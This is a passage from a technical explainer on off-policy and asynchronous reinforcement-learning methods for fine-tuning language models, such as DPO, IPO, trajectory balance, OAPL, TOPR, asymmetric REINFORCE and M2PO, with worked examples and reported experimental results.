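$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

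To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and substitute that into the objective. The reference terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest at $\pi=\pi^*$.

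Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, with reference probability 0.5 each, rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. Their unnormalised probabilities are $0.5e$ and $0.5$, so the best policy generates $a$ 73 per cent of the time and $b$ 27 per cent. It still generates the worse response because eliminating it would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the expected reward.

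Nobody can generate text from the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The logarithm of the formula is more useful:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$$

The value term $V^*(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, and in the example it is 0.62. The left-hand side is $\log(0.73/0.5)=0.38$ for $a$, which matches $1-0.62$, and $\log(0.27/0.5)=-0.62$ for $b$, which matches $0-0.62$.

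This equation contains no average over the policy's responses. It holds for each response separately, whoever wrote it, so a loss can penalise violations of it on data from any behaviour policy $\mu$:

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-r(x,y)+V^*(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The loss is zero at $\pi^*$ for every $\mu$. If 90 per cent of the data are copies of $a$, $a$ counts for more in the loss, but both squared terms are still zero at 73 to 27. The data must still have coverage, because a response that never appears adds nothing to the loss, so minimizing the loss can't correct its probability.

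Long responses also cause less trouble here than for importance weights, because the loss contains the logarithm of a probability ratio rather than the ratio itself. With the token ratios from the earlier calculation, the log-ratio of a 10,000-token response varies by about 10 in either direction, so the importance weight varies by a factor of about 22,000 in either direction.

### Preference pairs: DPO and IPO

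With human comparisons there are no scores to put into the equation, only pairs in which an annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and subtracting the equation for $y_l$ from the equation for $y_w$ removes the value term. That is the derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO) by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The policy's own log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, takes the place of the reward model's score. Call it the implied reward, $s_\theta(y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Training then makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible:

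$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the two-response example, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose $a$ 73 per cent of the time. The loss is lowest when the policy's log-odds equal 1, which means the policy also chooses $a$ 73 per cent of the time.

The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size is scaled by $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implied reward minus the preferred one's. If the model already gives the preferred response an implied reward 3 points higher, the factor is 0.05, and if it gives the rejected response the 3-point lead, the factor is 0.95. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the language model could degenerate, because training kept pushing the two responses apart at full strength even after the model had learned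 the pair.

With models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues still preferred data that came from the reference model. When a public dataset came from a model they didn't have, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference. The derivation doesn't require this step, but they intended it to reduce the gap between the reference and the true source of the data.

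DPO handles unanimous preferences poorly. If every annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then never produces $y'$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that small samples can produce such unanimity by chance. If 80 per cent of people prefer $y$, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. The researchers argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less because, in practice, the reward model underfits such data and never reaches infinite scores.

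Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one from the data source. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The same closed form applies, and the value term cancels in the same way. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss for a pair:

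$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. The loss pushes the two responses apart until the log-ratio reaches $1/(2\tau)$ and pulls them back together if they go past it. With equal reference probabilities, unanimous annotators and $\tau=1$, IPO settles at 62 to 38, whereas DPO keeps moving towards 100 to 0.

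Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also proved that the IPO loss has exactly one minimum if the data source and the reference model can produce the same set of responses. IPO accepts data from any source, but the policy at that minimum depends on the source, because a response's score is its win rate against that source's responses. If nearly every comparison involves a poor response, a good answer and a middling one both win almost every time, so IPO hardly separates them.

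### Scored responses: trajectory balance and OAPL

The squared loss applies directly when a reward model or a checker has scored each response. The remaining problem is that the value term $V^*(x)$ is unknown in advance.

#### Trajectory balance

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, borrow a loss from generative flow networks, a family of models that learn to produce objects in proportion to a given score:

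$$L_{\mathrm{TB}}=\Big(\log\frac{Z(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big)^2$$

This is the earlier squared violation divided by $\beta^2$. To estimate the normaliser, the method computes $r/\beta-\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each of $K$ responses to the same prompt. At the best policy all $K$ values equal $\log Z(x)$, so their mean estimates it. The loss is then the variance of these values, and training makes them equal. The $K$ responses can come from any mixture of sources.

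Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that minimising this variance is the same as following a familiar update. It is REINFORCE with the group's mean as its baseline, with the KL penalty inside the score and no importance weights. For the two-response example, let $q$ be the share of $a$ in the data and $p$ its current probability under the learner. The average step in the log-odds of $a$ is proportional to

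$$q(1-q)\Big(1-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

The step is zero at $p=0.73$ for every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. The uncorrected update in the first toy example, $q-p$, pulled the learner towards imitating its data. Here lopsided data only slow the learning. Starting from $p=0.5$, the first factor is 0.25 with balanced data and 0.09 if 90 per cent of the data are $a$.

In the full system, TBA, all processors but one generate responses for a shared store, and a single trainer uses them to update the model. The loss is noisy because it is computed over whole responses, so Bartoldson and colleagues used about 20 responses per prompt, compared with about four in similar methods.

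One test of TBA used preference tuning on summaries of Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. On the same number of processors, TBA trained about five times as fast as an asynchronous version of DPO already optimised for speed. With a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, TBA and PPO each won 86 per cent of comparisons, online DPO won 85 per cent, and RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, won 82 per cent. All four models stayed about equally close to the reference model. A larger, stronger reward model judged the comparisons, so the win rates measure agreement with that model, not with people.

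On grade-school mathematics with checked answers, a one-billion-parameter model trained 1.5 times as fast with TBA as with asynchronous DPO and ended 1.8 percentage points more accurate. TBA was also nearly 50 times as fast as VinePPO, the only other method with comparable accuracy. That comparison is weak evidence about the loss, since VinePPO doesn't run asynchronously and its results came from an earlier publication. The version of the paper presented at NeurIPS 2025 extends the experiments to models of up to seven billion parameters, and Bartoldson and colleagues report speed-ups of four times or more.

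#### OAPL

Ritter and colleagues use a different reference. In their method, OAPL (short for "Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy"), the KL penalty measures distance from the lagged model that generated the data, $\mu$, and there is no penalty towards the original model. This choice makes the value term easy to estimate. The normaliser is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and the reference model has just written a group of $G$ of them:

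$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\Big)$$

For a very small $\beta$ this is close to the best reward in the group, and for a very large one it is close to the mean. The loss is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}-r(x,y_i)+\hat V(x)\Big)^2$$

It uses the probabilities that the generation software itself reported, so the gap between the two programs needs no separate correction.

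The estimate of the value term is more sensitive to the source of the responses than the rest of the loss is. In the two-response example, balanced data give the correct value of 0.62, but data with 90 per cent $a$ would give 0.93, and no policy could then satisfy both equations. OAPL works well with old data, but data from unrelated sources would make its value estimate wrong. It therefore empties its store of responses each time it copies new weights to the generator, so that every estimate uses responses from one version. TBA's batch mean doesn't need this precaution.

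Ritter and colleagues also depart from the theory in their experiments by setting $\beta$ separately in the value estimate and in the loss, which gives them more freedom in tuning. If the two values differ, the equations are generally inconsistent, and the trained model is a compromise between them.

Ritter and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with OAPL, copying its weights to the generator every 50 updates. The baseline was GRPO with importance weights for the software mismatch, on data at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts per problem. GRPO's responses lost most of their variety during training, but OAPL's did not. OAPL training also remained stable with 100 updates between copies. Because the comparison changed both the loss and the copying interval,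 the gain can't be attributed to the loss alone. Ritter and colleagues credit both changes for the preserved variety.

The programming experiment went further off-policy. Ritter and colleagues started from the 14-billion-parameter model that was also the base for DeepCoder, an openly released model trained with a variant of GRPO. They generated eight programs for each problem in DeepCoder's training set, dropped the problems that the base model never solved, and trained for one pass of about 400 updates without refreshing the data. They then generated new programs for 4,000 problems and trained on them for four passes.

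The model trained with OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using about 200,000 generated programs against DeepCoder's 650,000. Some of DeepCoder's programs had a shorter length limit, and counting those as half brings its total to 580,000. The match in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in generated programs, because Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6 per cent and used the lower score they measured. They also reported whichever of four OAPL checkpoints did best on the benchmark itself. Tests determined the reward in every case.

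The moving reference creates a problem for RLHF that these experiments couldn't detect. Each time the weights are copied to the reference, the KL penalty starts again from the current model. If every round reached its exact optimum, the probability of $a$ in the two-response example would rise from 50 per cent to 73, then 88, then 95, so in the long run nothing would keep the model near its starting point. This drift does no harm if the reward is for a correct answer, but with a learned reward model OAPL would need a separate penalty for moving away from the original model.

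Other developers subtract the group's mean reward instead of estimating the value term. According to Ritter and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its large open model Kimi K2 this way. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* points out that expanding the square turns this loss into ordinary REINFORCE plus a penalty on squared log-ratios. Regression losses are a minority choice, since PPO and GRPO still dominate current training, according to Yang and colleagues.

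### Why old failures are dangerous

The regression losses stop adjusting a response's log-ratio once it reaches a target value, but plain REINFORCE has no such target. On old data with a reward of 1 for success and $-1$ for failure, it raises $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ for successes and lowers it for failures. The increases for successes shrink as their log-probabilities approach the maximum of 0, but REINFORCE can keep lowering failures indefinitely because log-probabilities have no minimum.

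The gradient has the same asymmetry. If every response has its own adjustable score, or logit, an update moves that logit in proportion to $1-\pi_\theta(y)$. Updates that raise the logit of a successful response therefore shrink as its probability approaches 1, while those that lower the logit of a failed response grow as its probability approaches 0. This is harmless in on-policy training, because a response that the model no longer writes drops out of the data, but a stored dataset keeps supplying it at the old rate. In a real network all responses share parameters, so continuing to lower the logit of a response that has practically disappeared also distorts the others.

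Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, observed this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school word problems. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first and then ruined it. By the end, most outputs no longer contained the phrase "The answer is", which the checker searched for. PPO stopped improving early because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range, and DPO did better than both.

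Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a truncated importance weight for the whole response, $\min(\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y),\,1)$. A failure that had probability 0.10 when it entered the data and has probability 0.001 now gets a weight of 0.01. Failures therefore affect training less as the model becomes less likely to produce them, as they would with on-policy sampling. Successes keep full weight because an importance weight would shrink the update for good responses that the model rarely writes, where the update is most useful. The researchers prove that the objective stays bounded if the weight on failures can fall to zero, and that any positive minimum makes it unbounded.

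TOPR was more accurate than the other three methods on the word problems, and it nearly doubled the base model's accuracy on harder competition problems. Training on the successes alone was stable but clearly worse, so the failures are also useful for training. Ordinary importance weights did as well as TOPR under normal settings, where a limit on the size of each update hid their instability. When the limit was loosened and 60 per cent of the data were failures, training with importance weights made the model worse, while TOPR still improved it.

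#### Lowering the baseline

Asymmetric REINFORCE doesn't need the probabilities that the data source assigned to its responses. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) uses the REINFORCE update without importance weights and subtracts from each reward a baseline $V$ slightly below the mean reward of the data, so successes count for a little more than failures.

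In on-policy training the baseline only affects noise. On old data it decides where training ends, as Arnal and colleagues prove for policies with one logit per response. Their formula can be applied to the three responses from the discussion of importance weights, where the mean reward of the data is 0.6. What matters is each response's share of the data times its reward minus the baseline:

| Response | Share of data | Reward | Pull, baseline 0.6 | Final probability | Pull, baseline 0.5 | Final probability |
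|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.30 | 0% | −0.25 | 0% |
| $b$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 | 100% | 0.20 | 75% |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0% | 0.15 | 25% |

With the baseline at the mean, the policy ends up producing only $b$, because $b$ is common in the data, even though $c$ scores twice as high. Later rounds cannot recover $c$ because the policy no longer produces it. With the baseline 0.1 lower, the policy still produces $c$. If training is repeated on fresh data from this new policy, with the baseline again 0.1 below the mean, the formula gives $c$ a probability of 100 per cent.

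The experiments showed the same sharp change. Arnal and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on competition problems with checked answers, scored 1 or $-1$, and refreshed the generator only every 250 updates. All seven runs with the baseline at the mean collapsed, while those with the baseline 0.1 lower stayed stable. Lowering the baseline further also kept training stable but slowed learning. In the same setting, the method learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though they say this comparison needs more testing.

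*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an independent comparison of asymmetric REINFORCE and GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric REINFORCE had the higher average, 48.4 per cent against 46.4, but GRPO scored higher on the three competition sets, including AIME 2025 (18.5 per cent against 14.2).

TOPR and asymmetric REINFORCE seem to conflict on how much failures should count. Le Roux and colleagues found the best accuracy when successes made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the effective data, and they object that a baseline low enough to guarantee stability discards the failures. Arnal and colleagues want failures to count for less. The difference probably comes from the weights. TOPR reduces the weight of failures that the model no longer produces, so it can train on many of them. Asymmetric REINFORCE doesn't make this correction, so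 it needs a surplus of successes to balance the failures. Even under the theorem for asymmetric REINFORCE, the logit of $a$ falls forever in the tabular case. That doesn't matter if $a$ has its own parameter, but it might in a neural network.

*ASymPO* (2026) points out that the positive and negative parts of the loss can fail to cancel even when a group's advantages sum to zero, because each advantage is multiplied by the response's current log-probability. In asynchronous training, the learner has been updated since it generated the group, so those log-probabilities may no longer be on a common scale.

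### Limits of the guarantee

The best policy minimizes the regression losses whatever the source of the data. This guarantee assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and responses that cover everything the model might write.

Coverage of the possible responses is the condition that fails most easily. Suppose that $a$, $b$ and a third response $c$ are possible but the data contain only $a$ and $b$. A policy that produces $c$ 90 per cent of the time and divides the rest between $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 73 to 27 has a trajectory-balance loss of zero and the same DPO loss as the best policy. Because DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses, it can also fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. OAPL's value term rules out the policy in this example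 by fixing the individual probabilities of $a$ and $b$, but it doesn't determine how the model divides the remaining probability among responses absent from the data.

The source of the data matters again when the model is limited. Suppose a model can't tell $b$ from $c$ and must multiply both of their reference probabilities by the same factor. Let $b$ have reward 1, let $a$ and $c$ have reward 0, and let half of the data be $a$. No policy available to the model satisfies all three equations, so minimizing the variance loss produces a compromise weighted by the data. If the other half is 90% $b$ and 10% $c$, the model raises the probabilities of $b$ and $c$ by a factor of 2.5 relative to $a$. If that half is 10% $b$ and 90% $c$, the factor is 1.1. Real networks are flexible, but they share parameters across millions of prompts, so some such compromise is likely.

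For finite data, Cao and colleagues bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The bound for the variance loss shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. It also grows with the distance between the data and the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, because a policy that the data barely cover can score well by chance. Lowering the baseline also helps here because, with the KL penalty, lowering it by a constant is equivalent to adding some imitation of the data, which makes the method pessimistic about responses that are rare in the data. The data then need to cover only the policy used for comparison. The baseline reduction should shrink as the dataset grows, and the proof needs an extra assumption about the set of policies that the model can represent.

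All of this also assumes that the model's token choices fully determine the text. Cao and colleagues note that if a model calls a search engine or another tool with unpredictable results, the equation holds only on average over those results, not for each response. The update then generally changes the policy even when it is already the best one.

Fresh data still matter, even with a loss that accepts old data. Bartoldson and colleagues varied how often TBA drew on the most recent responses in the summarisation task. The win rate was 67 per cent when TBA used recent responses for 40 per cent of prompts, 82 per cent when it used them for 50 per cent, and 80 per cent when it used them for 60 per cent.

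## Training on responses from slightly older versions

Losses and corrections that tolerate old data let a system generate responses and train at the same time, whereas synchronous training waits for the slowest response in each batch. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, says that generation takes 50 to 80 per cent of the time in a training step. At one point in its mathematics runs, the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the average one 3,536. If every generation slot waits for the longest response to finish, the slots are idle for an average of 88 per cent of that time.

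### How asynchronous training works

Asynchronous training runs generation and updates side by side on separate processors:

1. The generators write responses with the latest weights they have received. They record each token's probability and the version of the model that wrote it.
2. A reward model or a checker scores each finished response, which then waits in a pool.
3. The trainer takes a batch as soon as the pool holds enough responses, and updates its own copy of the model.
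4. After every update, or every few updates, the trainer copies its weights to the generators.

In the simplest arrangement, the generators write the next batch while the trainer learns from the previous one, so every response comes from a model that is one update behind. The lag grows if the trainer copies its weights to the generators less often, if a response takes several updates to write, or if it waits in the pool.

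New weights are often ready while a response is still being generated. Some systems start more responses than they need and discard those still unfinished when the batch is full. This biases the data towards short answers, although in Hu and colleagues' logs the most useful prompts for GRPO training were those of medium difficulty, which had longer answers than the easy ones. Other systems load the new weights and continue the same response. The generator must then recompute its stored intermediate results for all the text so far, which takes a lot of compute for long responses. DORA keeps several versions of the model running and finishes each response with the version that started it.

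Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide the lag into a part that builds up during writing and a part that builds up in the pool. Let version $v_t$ write token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, let the trainer be at version $c$ when the response is complete, and let it use the response at version $j$. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t)}_{\text{average lag}}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting}}$$

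Suppose version 10 of the model generates the first 400 tokens of a response and version 12 generates the other 600. The trainer is at version 13 when the response is complete and trains on it at version 18. The generation lag averages 1.8 updates and the waiting lag is 5, so the average token is 6.8 updates old.

Generation lag is hard to avoid with long answers, but much of the waiting lag has no benefit. If the generators produce responses faster than the trainer can use them, the pool grows. The responses waiting in it become one update older with each update, and training gets no faster. If a trainer takes 12 groups of responses per update from a pool that stays at 96 groups, the average group waits eight updates.

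Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards surplus responses, starting with the stalest. It rejects a larger share of responses the further the pool exceeds a target size. Ranking by raw age would mostly remove long answers to hard problems, so PACE counts waiting lag in full but discounts generation lag if newer versions of the model still give the text nearly the same probabilities.

PACE was tested by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with checked answers. Average accuracy on six competition benchmarks was 41.3 per cent with PACE, 36.3 without filtering and 41.1 with synchronous training. The choice of which responses to discard mattered, since a variant that ranked them by generation lag alone got 36.2 per cent, no better than no filtering, although it used the same rule as PACE for how much to reject. In a second test, where a smaller model could run code,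 every variant raised accuracy, from 29.2 per cent without filtering to between 44.2 and 47.9. In a timing test on six GPUs, an update took 28 seconds with PACE, 26 without filtering and 97 with synchronous training.

### A test with a preference reward

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the main test with a reward learned from preferences. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, stood in for human judges. It relabelled a dataset of human comparisons, and a 410-million-parameter reward model learned from the new labels. Pythia language models then trained against the small reward model, and the gold model judged how often their summaries beat human-written ones. This setup reveals when a policy exploits the small model's mistakes, because its score from the small model rises but its win rate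 under the gold model does not.

To control the lag, the researchers generated $N$ mini-batches of responses at a time and made one update from each before generating again. With $N=1$, all the data are on-policy. With $N=64$, the responses are up to 63 updates old, and the run of 256 updates has only four rounds of generation.

PPO's win rate was highest at $N=1$ and fell roughly with the logarithm of $N$. Two mini-batches per round did almost as well as one, while training on very old data gave clearly worse results. On a plot of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model, the runs for all values of $N$ lay on the same curve, but runs on older data had moved less far along it by the end. Lag therefore slowed PPO's learning without worsening the trade-off between win rate and KL. Longer training might have closed the gap, but the experiment didn't test this because all the runs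 had the same length.

The choice of loss strongly affected how well training tolerated old data. PPO was best with on-policy data but lost much of its win rate as $N$ grew. So did RLOO, even in a version modified to handle old data. Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to two new responses ranked by the reward model, tolerated old data best. At $N=4$ it reached a higher win rate at a lower KL than the others, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

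DPO's robustness to lag seems to come from contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one, rather than from using two responses per prompt where PPO and RLOO use one. When the researchers tried plain fine-tuning on the better of two responses, performance still deteriorated with lag.

Larger policies also tolerated lag better. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy ended close to the best result even at $N=64$, whereas the 410-million-parameter policy's results varied widely. A larger reward model didn't improve tolerance to lag. It let the policy reach the same win rate at a lower KL, but the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate at $N=64$.

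#### The time saved

Noukhovitch and colleagues then built a truly asynchronous system with a lag of one update. It matched the final win rate and KL of synchronous training at all three policy sizes, and at 2.8 billion parameters it was 25 per cent faster. Part of the speedup came from software, because the synchronous runs generated text with a slower training library.

The comparison for a general chatbot is cleaner, because both systems used the fast generation library on one GPU and trained on seven others. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the reward model was trained on preference labels from GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the judge, the synchronous and asynchronous models each beat human-written answers 57.2 per cent of the time, but the asynchronous run took 38 per cent less time.

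Asynchronous training of a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems with checked answers, took 129 minutes and reached 52.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 218 minutes and 52.2 per cent for synchronous training. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this run 68 per cent faster and the chatbot run 38 per cent faster, but the first figure is the increase in speed and the second is the reduction in time. The time saved was 41 per cent on GSM8K and 38 per cent for the chatbot, which gives little support to the suggestion that asynchronous training suits reasoning tasks better than chat.

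Two further changes sped up training but increased the KL divergence needed to reach a given win rate, and with it the risk that the policy exploits the reward model. If generation was the bottleneck, the trainer could make two or three updates from each batch, which raised the win rate per response in the two smaller models. If training was the bottleneck, the generators could produce four responses per prompt, and the trainer used only the best and the worst. The score gap between those two was about twice as large as usual, so training needed half as many steps, and the whole run was 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training.

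### Why a failing run can look healthy

Lag reduced the win rate gradually in those experiments, but in longer runs with checked answers it can make a model's performance collapse suddenly. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters on competition mathematics, using GRPO without extra correction for lag. They varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the synchronisation interval $S$, the number of updates between successive copies of the weights. The lag rises from 0 to $S-1$ within each interval and averages $(S-1)/2$.

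The table shows how many updates each run made before its reward collapsed. Both model sizes gave identical results:

| Learning rate | $S=8$ | $S=16$ | $S=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product $S\eta$. In this grid, runs were stable up to a product of $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ and above. Further runs with the larger model at $S=32$ were still stable at $2.56\times10^{-6}$. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to $1/S$, so doubling the interval roughly halves it. Once the processors are always busy, a longer interval only forces the trainer to take smaller steps.

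The time of collapse follows a different rule. In every run that failed, the number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate was $3.2\times10^{-5}$, whatever the interval. The agreement is exact partly because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the next copy of the weights. At $S=32$ and the highest learning rate, for example, the result shows only that the model failed within the first 32 updates. Most settings were run only once, though three repeats for the larger model at $S=32$ gave the same times.

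An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained at $S=16$ had twice the budget. It failed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates, and the cumulative learning rate at failure was $6.4\times10^{-5}$ each time.

Song and colleagues explain both rules with a model of drift. Old data bias each update, and the bias grows with the distance the learner has moved since the last copy, and so roughly with $S\eta$. If the bias pushes the learner further in the direction it has just taken, each step reinforces the next. Random noise in the gradients outweighs this feedback below a threshold, but above it the learner drifts steadily in one direction. Adam-family optimisers rescale steps to a similar size regardless of gradient size, so the distance covered depends on the sum of the learning rates. The run fails when the learner leaves the region where old data still give usable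 updates. Song and colleagues prove only a limit on the size of the bias, and they assume that it reinforces the drift and persists from one copy to the next.

Rising reward is then weak evidence that a run is stable. The Qwen3 model failed after 64 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. At $2\times10^{-7}$, it covers the same distance in smaller steps and collapses after 320 updates. Because the run lasts five times as long, an engineer who lowers the rate may well conclude that the problem has gone away. A convincing test has to last longer than the budget divided by the learning rate. At $10^{-7}$ that is 640 updates, and the Qwen3 run was still stable after about 800. The larger Llama model remained stable for about 1,400 updates at four learning rates below the boundary, more than twice as long as an unstable run would have lasted under the budget.

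#### Gradients that keep pointing the same way

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) propose a rise in the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients as a warning sign that appears before the reward falls. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. In synchronous training it stayed near 0. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on data 16 updates old, it started to rise around step 80, and the reward collapsed around step 150.

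The warning isn't reliable. In Song and colleagues' runs just beyond the stability boundary, the similarity fell to the level of a stable run and rose only as the reward dropped. Xu and colleagues' small model collapsed sooner with longer lags, after about 220 steps with a lag of 8, 150 with a lag of 16 and 130 with a lag of 32, all at the same learning rate. Song and colleagues, however, found that the interval didn't affect when training collapsed. The theory of drift allows the interval to affect the time of collapse when the drift hasn't reached full speed.

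Xu and colleagues' method, GAC, uses the similarity between successive gradients to control the updates. It leaves the update unchanged if the similarity is below 0.05 and skips it if the similarity is 0.3 or higher. In between, it shrinks the part of the gradient that points along the previous one. At a similarity of 0.2, for example, only a quarter of that part remains. With a lag of 16, GAC came within about half a percentage point of the accuracy of synchronous training on all four models tested.

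### The dispute over tolerable lag

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, report much greater tolerance with their method, M2PO, which matches on-policy training using responses at least 256 updates old. They began by removing clipping from GRPO at that lag. The model at first learned much faster than with clipping, in some cases as fast as with on-policy data, and then collapsed. Old responses thus contain enough information to learn from, and clipping discards some of it. In a sample of 90 million training tokens, the ratios furthest from 1 tended to occur where the model was least certain of the next token. The words that GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which open steps in an argument.

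*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* also finds usable information in old responses. It traces the collapse to badly scored responses containing a token that the learner has since become much less likely to write. The damage comes from training on the text after that token. Clipping may miss this because each token's ratio leaves out the probability of the text before it, so the later tokens can have ordinary ratios and the update keeps making them less likely.

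M2PO replaces the fixed clipping range for each token with a limit for the whole batch of $N$ tokens:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log r_i)^2\le 0.04$$

If the average is too high, the algorithm drops the token with the largest value and repeats this until the average is within the limit. Like PPO, it considers only tokens that the update would move further from the behaviour policy. An average of 0.04 corresponds to a typical ratio about 20 per cent away from 1, close to the usual clipping range, but a single token's ratio may be much further from 1 if the rest of the batch stays close. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GRPO clipped 1.22 per cent of tokens at a lag of 256 and M2PO dropped 0.06 per cent.

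Two other groups have since tested M2PO at much shorter lags. These are average accuracies on mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with rewards from checked answers throughout:

| Test | Model | Lag | Baseline without lag | Baseline with lag | M2PO with lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Zhao and Chen | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 256 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Zheng, Zhao and Chen | Qwen3-8B-Base | 256 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
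| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16 | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 16 | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | about 8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 |

Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with BAPO, a method by Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) that adjusts the clipping bounds during training because low-scoring responses dominate the gradient on old data. BAPO averaged 22.0 per cent on the Llama model and 49.3 per cent on Qwen3-8B. In Li and colleagues' second test, which used code execution, M2PO reached 39.1 per cent, compared with 45.1 per cent for synchronous training.

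#### What the lag figures count

The published figures count different things:

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Lag in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | $N=64$ | Mini-batches per round of generation | 0 to 63 |
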